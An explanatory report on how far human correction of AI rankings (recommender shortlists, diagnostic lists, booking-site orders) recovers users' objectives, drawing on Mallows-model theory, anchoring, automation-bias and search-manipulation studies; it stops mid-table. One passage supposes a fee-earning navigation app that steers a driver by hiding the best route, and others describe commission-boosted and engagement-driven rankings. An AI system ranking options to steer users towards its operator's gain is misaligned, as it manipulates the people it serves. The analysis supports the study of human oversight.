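# Does human correction of an AI system's ranked outputs restore the user's objectives?

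## What does it mean to correct a ranked output, and when is the user's objective restored?

A *ranked output* is a list of options that an AI system has ordered by a score, or the top item or items of such a list. Many AI systems produce ranked outputs. A recruitment tool ranks applicants, a diagnostic program ranks the conditions that might explain a scan, a streaming service ranks songs, and a court's risk tool ranks defendants by their estimated chance of reoffending. A single recommendation can also count, because a program that proposes one diagnosis has usually scored several and shows only the top-ranked one.

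In most of these settings, a person makes the final decision. The recruiter can move an applicant up, the doctor can settle on another diagnosis, and the listener can skip a song or change a setting. *Correction* covers every such change, whether the person chooses another item, reorders the list, rejects it, or alters the instructions or settings that produce it. An *override* is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation in a single case. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that people often prefer this arrangement to keep human control, and hope that the person and the AI together will outperform either alone. They add that many studies have found pairs that do worse than the AI by itself.

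Whether correction works depends on the *user's objective*, meaning what the person, or the organisation they act for, wants the choice to achieve. It also depends on how the list was produced, because that determines what is left for the person to correct.

### From candidates to a shortlist

In a course for developers, Google divides a common type of recommender system into candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. On YouTube, the first stage reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Another model then scores these and selects about ten to display. The stages are separate because a slow, precise model cannot examine billions of items for each request.

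Candidate generation usually works by similarity. The system represents the user and every item as vectors (lists of numbers) and keeps the items whose vectors are close enough to the user's. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) writes this set as C(u) = {i ∈ I : sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ}, where I is the whole catalogue, f_u and f_i are the vectors for user and item, and τ is the threshold. Later models can order only the items in this set. Designers tune this stage to let through some irrelevant items to avoid losing relevant ones.

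The same stages appear when a language model does the ranking. In the film recommender of *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026), the first component computes one average vector for the films a user liked in conversation and another for those the user disliked, then uses both to score the rest of the catalogue. A language model reorders the resulting pool and returns ten titles. One variant skips the first stage and places all 6,924 titles in a single prompt, which is feasible for a catalogue of that size but hardly for one as large as YouTube's.

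Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, describes how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed. The system gathers posts from the accounts a user follows and removes those that break its rules. A lightweight model selects about 700 of them. Further models predict what the user will do with a post, such as like, skip or share it. The system computes a relevance score for about 500 posts and sorts them by score.

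A person can intervene at each point, though with different tools:

| Stage | What the system does | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collects the items that could appear | Follow, unfollow or mute an account; filter search results |
| Scoring | Predicts how this user will respond to each item | Hide a post; mark it "Not interested"; like or save it |
| Sorting | Puts the items in order of score | Switch to newest first; move items by hand |
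| Cutting to a shortlist | Displays the *k* highest-ranked options out of *n* | Choose a lower item; reject them all; ask for more |

Meta does not assign its controls to stages, so this report places them according to what Meta says they do. A choice from the shortlist settles only one case, and the user can choose only among items that survived every earlier cut. A change at an earlier stage affects all later lists, but the result depends on how the system applies it. For example, when a user marks a suggested post "Not interested", the system stops showing posts from that author and attempts to demote similar content, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. The user supplies one example, and a model determines what counts as similar.

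Such controls also assume that users can say what is wrong. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) objects to earlier designs, including one in which users specify the topics they want more or less of, because some people know only that something about their feed feels off.

### Mistakes and misaligned rankings

A list can be wrong because the system's estimate of what the user wants is inaccurate. In *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), a Spotify engineer recalls listening to sleep music at night and finding the weekly recommendations full of soft piano and synthesiser tracks. The story doesn't suggest a conflict of aims, since the engineer wanted new music to enjoy and Spotify was trying to supply it. The model had inferred the wrong tastes from the listening record. Spotify's remedy was a button that reduces the influence of a chosen playlist on later recommendations.

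A list can also be wrong because the system orders the options by a goal other than the user's. This is a *misaligned ranking*. For example, the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority analysed rankings on hotel booking sites and found that commission-based boosts, which move a hotel up the list in return for a higher commission, are common and strongly influence the default order. The traveller wants the best room for the money, but the site has an interest in the commission. Knowing the traveller's taste more exactly would not remove the boost. A filter would not remove it either, because the boost can still affect the order of the hotels that remain.

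The vendor's interest is one of several sources of misalignment. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes a typical industrial system as using engagement measures, such as clicks and viewing time, in the ranking stage and business objectives, including monetisation, in the re-ranking stage. Instagram predicts, among other things, how likely the first post is to keep the user spending time in the feed during that session. Someone who came for ten minutes of news from friends and stayed for an hour counts as a success by that measure, but may not have got much more of what they came for. None of the options on Meta's two pages lets a user remove this prediction from the score, although the chronological view removes personalised ordering altogether.

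Misalignment can arise without a commercial motive when a system learns the preferences of a group and serves a member who does not share them. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a population in which 99% of users want one thing and 1% want something completely different. An algorithm that maximises total welfare then follows only the majority's preference. The paper also distinguishes a *noisy* agent, which sometimes misreads its own true order of preference, from a *misaligned* agent, whose true order differs from the user's. For example, a recommender built for people who love comedies serves someone who likes horror films poorly, however accurately it ranks comedies.

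Song and colleagues also treat people as noisy, in that they may fail to recognise their own favourite. A user's choice is therefore only evidence of their objective, and a correction can fail to match that objective.

The cause of a ranking error may matter little for a single decision, since a traveller who spots the better hotel can book it either way. The cause matters a good deal when the system learns from the correction. A system that is mistaken about the user's goal can use the correction to move closer to that goal, while a misaligned system can use it to get better at predicting, for example, what will keep the user scrolling.

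### The share of the gap closed

To say how far a correction succeeds one needs the value of three outcomes, all judged by the user's objective: the AI's own choice, the choice after correction, and the best option that was available to the user. The *share of the gap closed* is then

(value after correction − value of the AI's choice) / (value of the user's best option − value of the AI's choice).

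Suppose the AI's choice is worth 40 points to the user, the corrected choice 70 and the best option 100. The correction gains 30 of a possible 60 points, so the share of the gap it closes is one half. A share of 1 means the correction fully restores the user's objective, and a share of 0 means the corrected choice is worth no more to the user than the AI's. The share is negative if the corrected choice is worth less than the AI's. For example, a corrected choice worth 30 points would give a share of −1/6. If the AI has already chosen the best option, there is no gap and the measure does not apply.

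The best option here means the best of all *n* options, including those the system left off the shortlist. If the most valuable item on the shortlist is worth 80 points, even someone who always picks the best item shown closes only two thirds of the gap.

The share of the gap closed is this reference's own measure, and few studies report it. Guo and colleagues propose the most similar published measure, which also runs from 0 to 1 but has different end points. Zero is the better of the scores that the person and the AI achieve separately, and 1 is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees both recommendations in each case and picks one. Their scale does not count a case as a loss when both recommendations are wrong, because the ideal decision-maker would also fail. The share of the gap closed does count it as a loss, because the user still did not get what they wanted.

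Guo and colleagues also split the shortfall from their ideal into two parts, and this split applies to any kind of override. People lose value by following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and they also lose value by following it in the wrong cases, even when the overall rate is right.

### What studies compare instead

Most experiments report the performance of the person alone, of the AI alone, and of the two together. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) say a team has complementary performance when it is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally treats this *complementarity* as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given task and data set.

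*Uplift* is a weaker condition, which requires only that the person do better with the AI than without it, even if the AI alone would do better still. Song and colleagues apply the word to whole populations and require that every type of user gain. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call uplift "augmentation" and the stronger condition "synergy".

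The table shows these comparisons alongside the share of the gap closed. The first two rows come from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. The clinical rows come from earlier studies reanalysed by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. The last column is calculated by counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and assuming that a correct answer is always available.

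| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Complementarity | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | yes | no | −0.15 |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | yes | yes | 0.63 |
| Reading knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | yes | no | −0.15 |
| Diagnosing colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | yes | yes | 0.27 |

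All four rows show uplift, but in the hotel-review and MRI tasks, the people who made the final decision were less accurate than the AI they were correcting. A study that compared only "person alone" with "person plus AI" would have counted both tasks as successes. This pattern is common. Across 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI.

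The MRI figures show how this happens. The radiologists first judged each scan unaided, then saw the output of a simulated AI system, then made a final decision. In 440 decisions they kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, and they were right in 202 and wrong in 238. Campagner and colleagues prove that, when the AI is more accurate than the human and the final decision follows any answer on which both agree, complementarity holds if and only if such overrides are right more often than wrong. The radiologists were still slightly more accurate than when working alone, because on other scans they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

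Complementarity can also leave most of the gap open. In the colorectal study, endoscopists working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but they closed about a quarter of the gap between the AI's accuracy and perfect accuracy. In more than half of the remaining errors, the endoscopist and the AI had both started with the wrong answer, and the endoscopist kept it.

Closing a large share of the gap doesn't guarantee uplift either. In the example with 40, 70 and 100 points, correction closes half the gap by reaching 70. That is a gain for a person who would have reached 50 without the AI, but a loss for one who would have reached 80.

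These comparisons are simplest where a correct answer exists. Song and colleagues point out that for films or routes, the performance of the algorithm alone can't be defined without the preferences of the person it serves, so their model compares each user with the same user unaided. Misaligned rankings often involve choices like these, where finding uplift doesn't show how much better the user's best option would have been.

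### Anchoring and automation bias

*Anchoring*, the pull of a value or an order seen first on a later judgement, can keep a person from making a correction even when the better option is on the screen. A doctor who reads an AI system's list of likely diagnoses before forming a view may rank them closer to the list's order than she would have unaided. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) represent this effect in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* as a weight on the algorithm's ordering.

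*Automation bias* means accepting automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and so following its errors or missing what it omits. Campagner and colleagues associate it with cases where the person's first judgement was right, the AI's advice was wrong, and the final decision was wrong.

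## How much can a user recover by choosing from the AI's shortlist?

Picking a different item from the shortlist is the simplest correction, since the user doesn't have to explain the choice or find the right setting. The user can do no better than the best item shown, and how good that item is depends on how the AI selected the options. How close the user comes to choosing it depends on their own judgement and on how strongly the AI's order sways that judgement.

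### Two imperfect rankings

Donahue and colleagues model a person and an algorithm with the same goal, finding the best of *n* items, numbered x₁ (the best) to xₙ (the worst). The algorithm ranks all *n* and shows the person its top *k*. The person then picks the one that comes highest in their own ranking. The algorithm alone determines the choice when *k* = 1, and the person alone does when *k* = *n*. In the paper's example, a doctor chooses a diagnosis. The algorithm has been trained on a large body of data and the doctor has talked to the patient, so each ranking draws on information the other lacks. Both rankings contain errors, and the researchers look for the *k* that gives the best chance of picking x₁.

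The errors follow the *Mallows model*, a standard model of imperfect rankings. It gives each possible ranking π the probability

P(π) = (1/Z) · exp(−φ · d(π*, π)).

Here π* is the true order, and d counts the pairs of items that π puts the wrong way round. The ranking x₁, x₃, x₂ has one such pair, and a complete reversal of three items has three. The number φ measures accuracy. Each additional wrong pair divides a ranking's probability by e^φ, which is about 2.7 when φ = 1. As φ approaches zero, all orders become equally likely. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

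### Good events and bad events

Donahue and colleagues compare the pair with the algorithm alone by looking at the cases where the two outcomes differ. In a *good event*, the algorithm ranks something else first, but the person picks x₁. In a *bad event*, the algorithm ranks x₁ first, but the person picks something else.

Suppose there are three items, of which x₁ is the best, and the algorithm shows the person its top two. The algorithm ranks the items x₃, x₁, x₂, and the person ranks them x₂, x₁, x₃, so neither puts x₁ first. The shortlist leaves out x₂, the person's mistaken favourite, and the person then chooses x₁ over x₃. This is a good event because the person and the algorithm together select the best item, which neither would have chosen alone.

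Exchanging x₁ and x₃ in both rankings gives the algorithm x₁, x₃, x₂ and the person x₂, x₃, x₁, so the person picks x₃ and overrides a correct recommendation. The paper proves that such exchanges match every good event with exactly one bad event. There are therefore equally many of each, and working together helps only if the good events are more likely.

Good events are more likely than bad ones when the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and err independently, and the algorithm shows exactly two items. The exchange removes one mistake from the algorithm's ranking, which makes that ranking more likely, but adds at least one to the person's ranking, which makes it less likely. Because the two are equally accurate, a bad event is never more likely than its good partner, and it is sometimes much less likely. For example, if the person has the correct order x₁, x₂, x₃ and the algorithm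 has x₃, x₁, x₂, the rankings contain two mistakes in total, and exchanging x₁ and x₃ in both raises the total to four.

The gain can still be small. The paper's appendix gives formulas for three items and a shortlist of two. With φ = 1 for both the person and the algorithm, each alone finds the best item 67% of the time, and together they find it 69% of the time. That counts as complementarity, but it closes only 8% of the gap between the algorithm's choice and the best option. The algorithm leaves the best item, x₁, out of its top two in 9% of cases, so even a person who always picked the better of the two would find x₁ only 91% of the time.

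The formulas also show that the pair outperforms both its members only when their accuracies are close. For the same person, who is right 67% of the time alone, the algorithm alone would have to be right between about 59% and 70% of the time. If the algorithm alone is right 87% of the time, letting this person choose from its top two lowers the result to 73%, which is still better than the person does alone.

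If the accuracies are swapped, so that the person is more accurate than the algorithm, the pair reaches 82%. A better algorithm helps by shortlisting x₁ more often, so improving it further adds little once x₁ is nearly always on the list. A more accurate person helps whenever x₁ is on the list. Donahue and colleagues prove this asymmetry only for three items and a shortlist of two, but they find the same pattern in a numerical test with ten items and a different model of error.

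### When the person anchors on the list

All of this assumes that the person's ranking owes nothing to the algorithm's. To model anchoring, Donahue and colleagues replace the distance in the Mallows formula with a weighted average:

(1 − w) · d(π*, π) + w · d(πᵃ, π),

where πᵃ is the ranking that the algorithm has actually produced. At w = 0 the person's errors scatter around the truth. At w = 1 they scatter around the algorithm's order, including whatever the algorithm got wrong.

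Someone who always took the AI's top item would do exactly as well as the algorithm. A fully anchored person in this model (w = 1) instead treats the algorithm's ranking as correct but makes mistakes in following it, so they add errors and no information. By Theorem 2 in the paper, this person and the algorithm together are strictly less likely to find the best item than the algorithm alone, however accurate either is, for any shortlist of more than one but fewer than *n* items.

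The proof uses the same exchange as before. Swapping two items in both rankings leaves the disagreements between the rankings unchanged, so the person's part is equally likely in the good and bad events. The algorithm's part is always more likely in the bad event, because the algorithm ranks x₁ first in that event.

For weights between 0 and 1, the paper has simulations but no theorem. The simulations cover five items, equally accurate parties, and weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The pair could still do better than either party alone when the weight was fairly small, the shortlist was short, or both. With stronger anchoring, showing a single item and letting the algorithm decide could be best. A second error model gave similar results. The simulations don't establish a general value of w at which collaboration stops helping.

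In the three-item case at φ = 1, the formula gives 62% for an anchoring weight of w = 0.5 and 55% for w = 1, compared with 67% for the algorithm alone. Even a half-anchored person therefore makes the result worse. The model takes w as given, so finding out how strongly real people anchor requires experiments.

### When the algorithm orders by another goal

In the model above, both parties want x₁. Song and colleagues keep the procedure but let the algorithm's true order differ from the user's, and find that the difference sometimes helps.

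In their example, a driver named Alice has three possible routes and prefers them in the order x₁, x₂, x₃. When she chooses among all three, she picks x₁ 90% of the time and mistakes x₂ for the best route the other 10%. If a navigation app shows her only x₁ and x₃, which she never confuses, she picks x₁ every time. The app wrongly ranks x₃ above x₂ by Alice's preferences, but this error helps her because it removes the only route she could mistake for x₁.

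Song and colleagues generalise this by comparing two algorithms that are identical except that one reverses a pair of items in the user's order. The reversal raises the user's expected gain if both items are among those the user values least, and lowers it if it moves the user's top item down. For a user who values only one item, the most helpful algorithm puts that item first and the others in reverse order, so that the items the user ranks closest to it are the least likely to appear on the shortlist. The least helpful algorithm puts that item last and keeps the others in the user's order.

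Reversals in the middle of the list tend to hurt when the user is a poor judge or when both reversed items are nearly as good as the favourite. They tend to help when the user is a reasonable judge, some other item is much more valuable, and the two reversed items are far apart in the user's order.

Misalignment therefore helps the user only when it affects options they would not want anyway and leaves their favourite near the top. Ranking by commission or viewing time does not guarantee this. For example, a hotel site that ranks by commission could move the low-commission bargain a traveller is looking for from first place to thirtieth.

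### When one shortlist serves many users

Song and colleagues then ask when a single algorithm can give uplift to every type of user. One favourable case is an algorithm that is as accurate as the user and agrees with the user about every item the user values. In that case, any shortlist longer than one item and shorter than the full set helps, even if the algorithm and the user disagree about all the worthless items.

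When users have different favourites, the size of the list limits how many of them it can help. Suppose each user values only one item. A fixed list that contains everyone's favourite makes every user better off than choosing alone, as long as it leaves out at least one item that is nobody's favourite. If the favourites do not all fit into the *k* places, a fixed list leaves at least one user with nothing, even though that user would have had some chance of getting their favourite by choosing alone.

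Varying the list at random can sometimes help these users. An unusual film that appears now and then is worth a lot to the few people who love it and does little harm to the others, who will usually pass over it. The paper proves that this randomness makes uplift for all users possible in some settings where a more accurate algorithm fails. It also proves that deciding whether any algorithm can achieve such uplift is computationally hard in general (NP-hard).

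To see how these aims conflict, the researchers took about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, designed menus of three from five kinds, and simulated users who sometimes misjudge their own taste. The menu that maximised total satisfaction helped clearly fewer people than the alternatives across most levels of user accuracy. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, every menu they tested helped a smaller share of people as users became better judges. This fits the route example, where the shortlist is useful only because Alice makes mistakes. Someone who could examine every option without error would gain nothing from a shorter list.

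### What the models assume

The benefits depend heavily on the person and the algorithm making independent errors. In the good event with three items, the algorithm removed x₂ because it did not share the person's mistake of ranking x₂ first. If both had ranked x₂ first, they would have chosen it. Donahue and colleagues list anchoring and shared sources of information as reasons why errors may not be independent. A doctor and a program that learned from the same records may well overlook the same disease. In the colorectal study, many of the errors that remained were shared.

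Both models also start with a complete set of *n* items that includes the best one. In practice, a recommender may have discarded the best film before ranking, and the best candidate may never have applied. Song and colleagues also assume that the designer knows how preferences vary across the population, an assumption they call almost certainly false in practice. They treat the shortlist as unordered, so users in their model don't favour an item because it is listed first.

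The most important assumption for misaligned rankings is that the algorithm isn't strategic. In both models it ranks the items and cuts the list without accounting for what the person will do next, but a seller's algorithm could take that into account. Suppose the navigation app earned a fee whenever Alice took x₂. It could show her only x₂ and x₃, and she would choose x₂ every time. She would be choosing freely and correctly between the two routes shown, but her choice would close none of the gap. Neither paper analyses such an algorithm, but it would work by the same mechanism that helped Alice before, since removing the right rival can steer her towards whichever route the app's designer prefers.

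### Shortlists in experiments

Experiments in which the AI and the person share a goal support part of the theory. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), 2,751 people labelled noisy photographs with one of 16 categories. A classifier that was right on about 85% of the images narrowed the categories to a shortlist of varying length. When the shortlist contained the right label, people were more likely to choose it from a shorter list than from a longer one, unless the images were very easy.

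The study also included a version with an "Other" button, which let people pick a label outside the list. They did better without the button, probably because the classifier was good at this task, so the list was more likely to contain the right label than to omit it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a misaligned ranking, which may leave out the options the user most needs.

Even a helpful closed list leads some people to answer wrongly when they would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count this as harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They assume that a person who finds the right label in a long list would also find it in a shorter list containing it. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the list omits the right label. Nobody can check the assumption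 directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different list. Under a weaker version, which experiments can test, the share of cases that meet those two conditions is a minimum for the average harm.

In data from photograph-labelling studies, every setting short of showing all the labels caused some harm. The settings with the highest average accuracy caused harm in more than 1% of cases. Average accuracy can therefore rise while some people are worse off, such as a patient whose doctor would have named the right disease without the program.

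A shortlist between the two extremes can still beat both the person and the AI. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, with 1,600 players of a wildfire game. At each step, the player chose which burning tile of a forest map to extinguish. An AI agent scored the tiles, and the system let the player choose only among those that scored close enough to the best. With the best setting for "close enough", players did 29.65% better than players without the system and 2.31% better than the AI alone. This result comes from a toy game in which the researchers found the best setting by trying many values on real players, and the AI was trained to pursue the players' own goal of less forest on fire.

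### Options that never reach the shortlist

A simple calculation shows what happens as the AI's goal moves away from the user's. The AI scores 100 options and shows the user the ten with the highest scores. The scores and the options' values to the user are both normally distributed. The user then picks the best of the ten without error. The correlation between score and value measures how well the ranking serves the user. At 0.5 the AI tends to favour options the user values, at 0 its ranking is unrelated to what the user values, and at −0.5 it tends to favour options the user would rather avoid.

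The figures in the table are this report's own calculations, based on the expected values of ordered normal draws, and not results from a published study. They are in standard deviations above or below the average option.

| Correlation | AI's top item | Best of the ten shown | Best of all 100 | Share of the gap closed | Share if the user takes the top item half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
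| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 2.51 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.50 | 2.51 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

A flawless chooser recovers a good deal even when the ranking runs against their objectives. But the share in the bottom row overstates how well they do, because the AI's own choice is so poor that almost any change is a large improvement. The user ends up with an option half a standard deviation above average and would do better with no ranking at all, since the best of ten options picked at random would be 1.54 standard deviations above average.

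The last column describes a user who half the time accepts the top item without looking at the others. Their average result is midway between the AI's choice and the best of the ten, which halves every share. Real users will also misjudge some of the options they examine, which lowers the shares further.

The rest of the shortfall comes from options the shortlist omits. The ten options shown include the user's best one in roughly half of all cases at a correlation of 0.5, one in ten at 0, and fewer than one in a hundred at −0.5. At a correlation of 0, showing 20 options instead of ten raises the share from 0.61 to 0.74, and showing 50 raises it to 0.90, but the user must then read half the catalogue.

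Rearranging the ten items would not change any of the shares for the flawless chooser, who already picks the best of them. To recover an option that the AI never showed, the user has to see a longer list, search independently, or change how the AI selects the items. The user has little way to tell from the shortlist that any of this is needed, because they have nothing to compare the ten options with.

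## Why do people's judgements move towards the AI's ranking?

Donahue and colleagues' model treats anchoring as a weight that the modeller sets, and at full weight the result is worse with the person than with the algorithm alone. Experiments with real people point to at least two reasons why judgements move towards the AI's ranking. People's estimates move towards a value they see first, even when that value carries no information. People also stop checking things that an automated aid checks for them.

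### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked them to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants said whether the true value was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then reached their own estimate by moving up or down from it. On the African countries question, the median estimate was 25 among people who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

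The two starting numbers differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, so about 36% of the difference remained in the estimates. Participants had watched the wheel produce the number at random, so they had no reason to give it any weight.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the given value, move towards what they believe, and stop too soon. The same thing happens when people produce the starting point themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on, and 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. The first few multiplications from the left give a larger starting point in the descending version. Both groups stopped far short of the correct answer, 40,320.

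A competing account, which psychologists call selective accessibility, holds that the number affects which facts people recall. To judge whether 65% is too high, people think of facts consistent with a high number, and those facts are still on their minds when they give their own estimate. This account fits the wheel experiment, where everyone had to compare the number with the true value before answering. It fits the multiplication task less well, because there is little evidence to recall. Each account may be right about some tasks.

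The accounts have different implications for a doctor reading an AI system's list of diagnoses. If she adjusts too little, she starts at the first diagnosis and moves down the list only until one seems plausible. If her recall is selective, reading the first diagnosis makes her notice the symptoms that fit it. Extra time could help a doctor who stops too early, but it could lead a doctor with selective recall to find more evidence for the first diagnosis.

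### Automation bias

Anchoring can occur without an automated aid, as the wheel-of-fortune experiment shows, whereas automation bias depends on how a person and an automated aid divide the work. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

*Automation*, a NASA report by Skitka from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

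Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none.

The aid still improved the overall result, from about 84 correct responses to 89. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) likewise report that most research on clinical decision support shows better performance overall, but that the new errors such systems introduce often go unrecognised.

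Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain these errors through attention. People with several tasks look less often at whatever an aid already monitors, or look at it without taking in what it shows. Some of Skitka's results fit this explanation. Participants who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions. But if the aid had freed much attention, one might expect participants who had it to do better with the joystick, and they did not differ significantly from those without it. They also found the experiment just as difficult.

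In another of Skitka's experiments, two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone, even though both members had instructions to monitor the events.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the first experiment as a warning about cockpit design. The experiment tested students in a basic simulator, so it is weak evidence about airline crews, although Skitka says a related simulation with pilots also found automation bias.

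### Commission and omission in a ranked list

Skitka calls it an *error of commission* when a person follows an aid's wrong instruction, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it. An *error of omission* is missing an event because the aid did not signal it.

A recruiter working from a ranked list of applicants can make both errors. She makes an error of commission if she interviews the top-ranked applicant although the CV on her screen shows that he lacks a required licence, and an error of omission if she never opens the application of a better candidate ranked 140th. A single mistake in the ranking can cause both, since an unsuitable applicant who moves into the top ten pushes someone else out.

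The recruiter needs different information to correct each error. She can discover the missing licence from the CV in front of her, but nothing on the shortlist points to the applicant in 140th place. In the flight simulator, by contrast, the gauges and the map showed every event that the aid missed.

Skitka distinguishes errors of commission made by people who never look at the other evidence from those made by people who look at it but give it too little weight. Making the CV easier to open might help a recruiter who hasn't read it, but it would do little for one who has read it and still trusts the score.

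The problem persists with newer systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

### The effect of order

A ranked list may contain only positions, with no numbers for people to anchor on. Search users click on high-ranked results more than on low-ranked ones, but this alone is weak evidence that position influences them, because a good search engine puts the better results first. Researchers separate the effects of position and quality by changing the order, as Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007) did with Google results in *In Google We Trust*. Students favoured links in high positions even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant to the search.

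In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Epstein and Robertson ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, using search rankings biased towards a candidate. They found that such rankings could shift voting preferences by 20% or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that people showed no awareness of it. In *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2016), they reported shifts as high as 80% in some demographic groups.

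These rankings were misaligned because a voter who wants to learn about the candidates gets an order that serves one of them. The voter can correct this with only a few extra clicks by opening the lower results first, but participants presumably did most of their reading in the order on the page.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, ran three more experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Without any countermeasure, the shift was 39.0%. Warning people that the ranking was biased reduced the shift but did not remove it. This suggests that people had followed the order partly because they didn't know about the bias, but that knowing about it was not enough to undo its effect.

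The evidence about real elections is weaker. To calculate the margin of victory that a biased ranking could overturn, Epstein and Robertson use the proportion of voters who are undecided and online and the proportion of those whom the ranking can sway. For example, if 10% of voters are undecided and online and a ranking can sway a fifth of them, it moves 2% of the electorate. This assumes that a rate measured in an experiment holds in a campaign, where voters also see the news, talk to other people and hear from rival candidates over many weeks. Epstein and Robertson also took part in all the replications described here, so the replications are not independent. The experiments do support the narrower claim that order alone can move the judgement of undecided people.

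### Measuring influence

When people give a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it. In 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, used the formula

I = (p − b) / (r − b),

where b is the prediction without the algorithm, r is the algorithm's prediction, and p is the prediction of a person who has seen it. Suppose someone would put a borrower's risk of default at 20%, the algorithm puts it at 60%, and the person settles on 40%. The influence is then 20/40, or 0.5, which means the person gave both views equal weight. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the algorithm, and 1 means that they adopted its prediction. This closely resembles a measure that other researchers call the *weight of advice*.

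The formula becomes unstable when the predictions are nearly equal, because it divides by a very small number. Green and Chen therefore left out cases where the two predictions differed by less than five percentage points.

Choices such as a diagnosis or a film can't be averaged like numbers, so researchers can measure the AI's influence by asking people to choose before and after they see its recommendation, and counting how often those who disagreed with it switch to it. A simpler measure is how often the final answer matches the AI's, but this overstates the AI's influence because some people would have given the same answer anyway.

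### When following the AI is reasonable

High influence doesn't by itself prove bias. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate a quantity, with independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. If the average squared error is V_P for the person and V_A for the AI, the most accurate combination gives the AI's estimate a weight of

V_P / (V_P + V_A).

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight to give the AI's advice is 0.5. If the AI's average squared error is a quarter of the person's, the best weight is 0.8, so a person whose judgements show an AI influence of 0.8 could be using the advice perfectly.

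The same reasoning applies to choices. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about 100 patients, and the program is right about 70 of them and the doctor about 20. A doctor who can't tell which cases are which does best to accept the program's answer every time, even though 30 of its answers will be wrong. On this view, a few examples of people following bad advice don't show that they defer too much. Better evidence would be that people follow bad advice about as readily as good advice when they have the means to tell them apart.

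Participants in Skitka's flight simulator could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, which were always right. They responded correctly on 94% of the events where the aid was right, and obeyed 65% of its wrong instructions. They were therefore somewhat selective, but much less so than the instruments allowed. Checking every instruction would have taken attention away from the joystick, so some of this reliance may have been sensible. But the demands of the joystick probably don't explain all of it, because students without the aid had the same joystick task and still responded correctly to about 84 of the 100 events.

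Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested the same point with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives these results:

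| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
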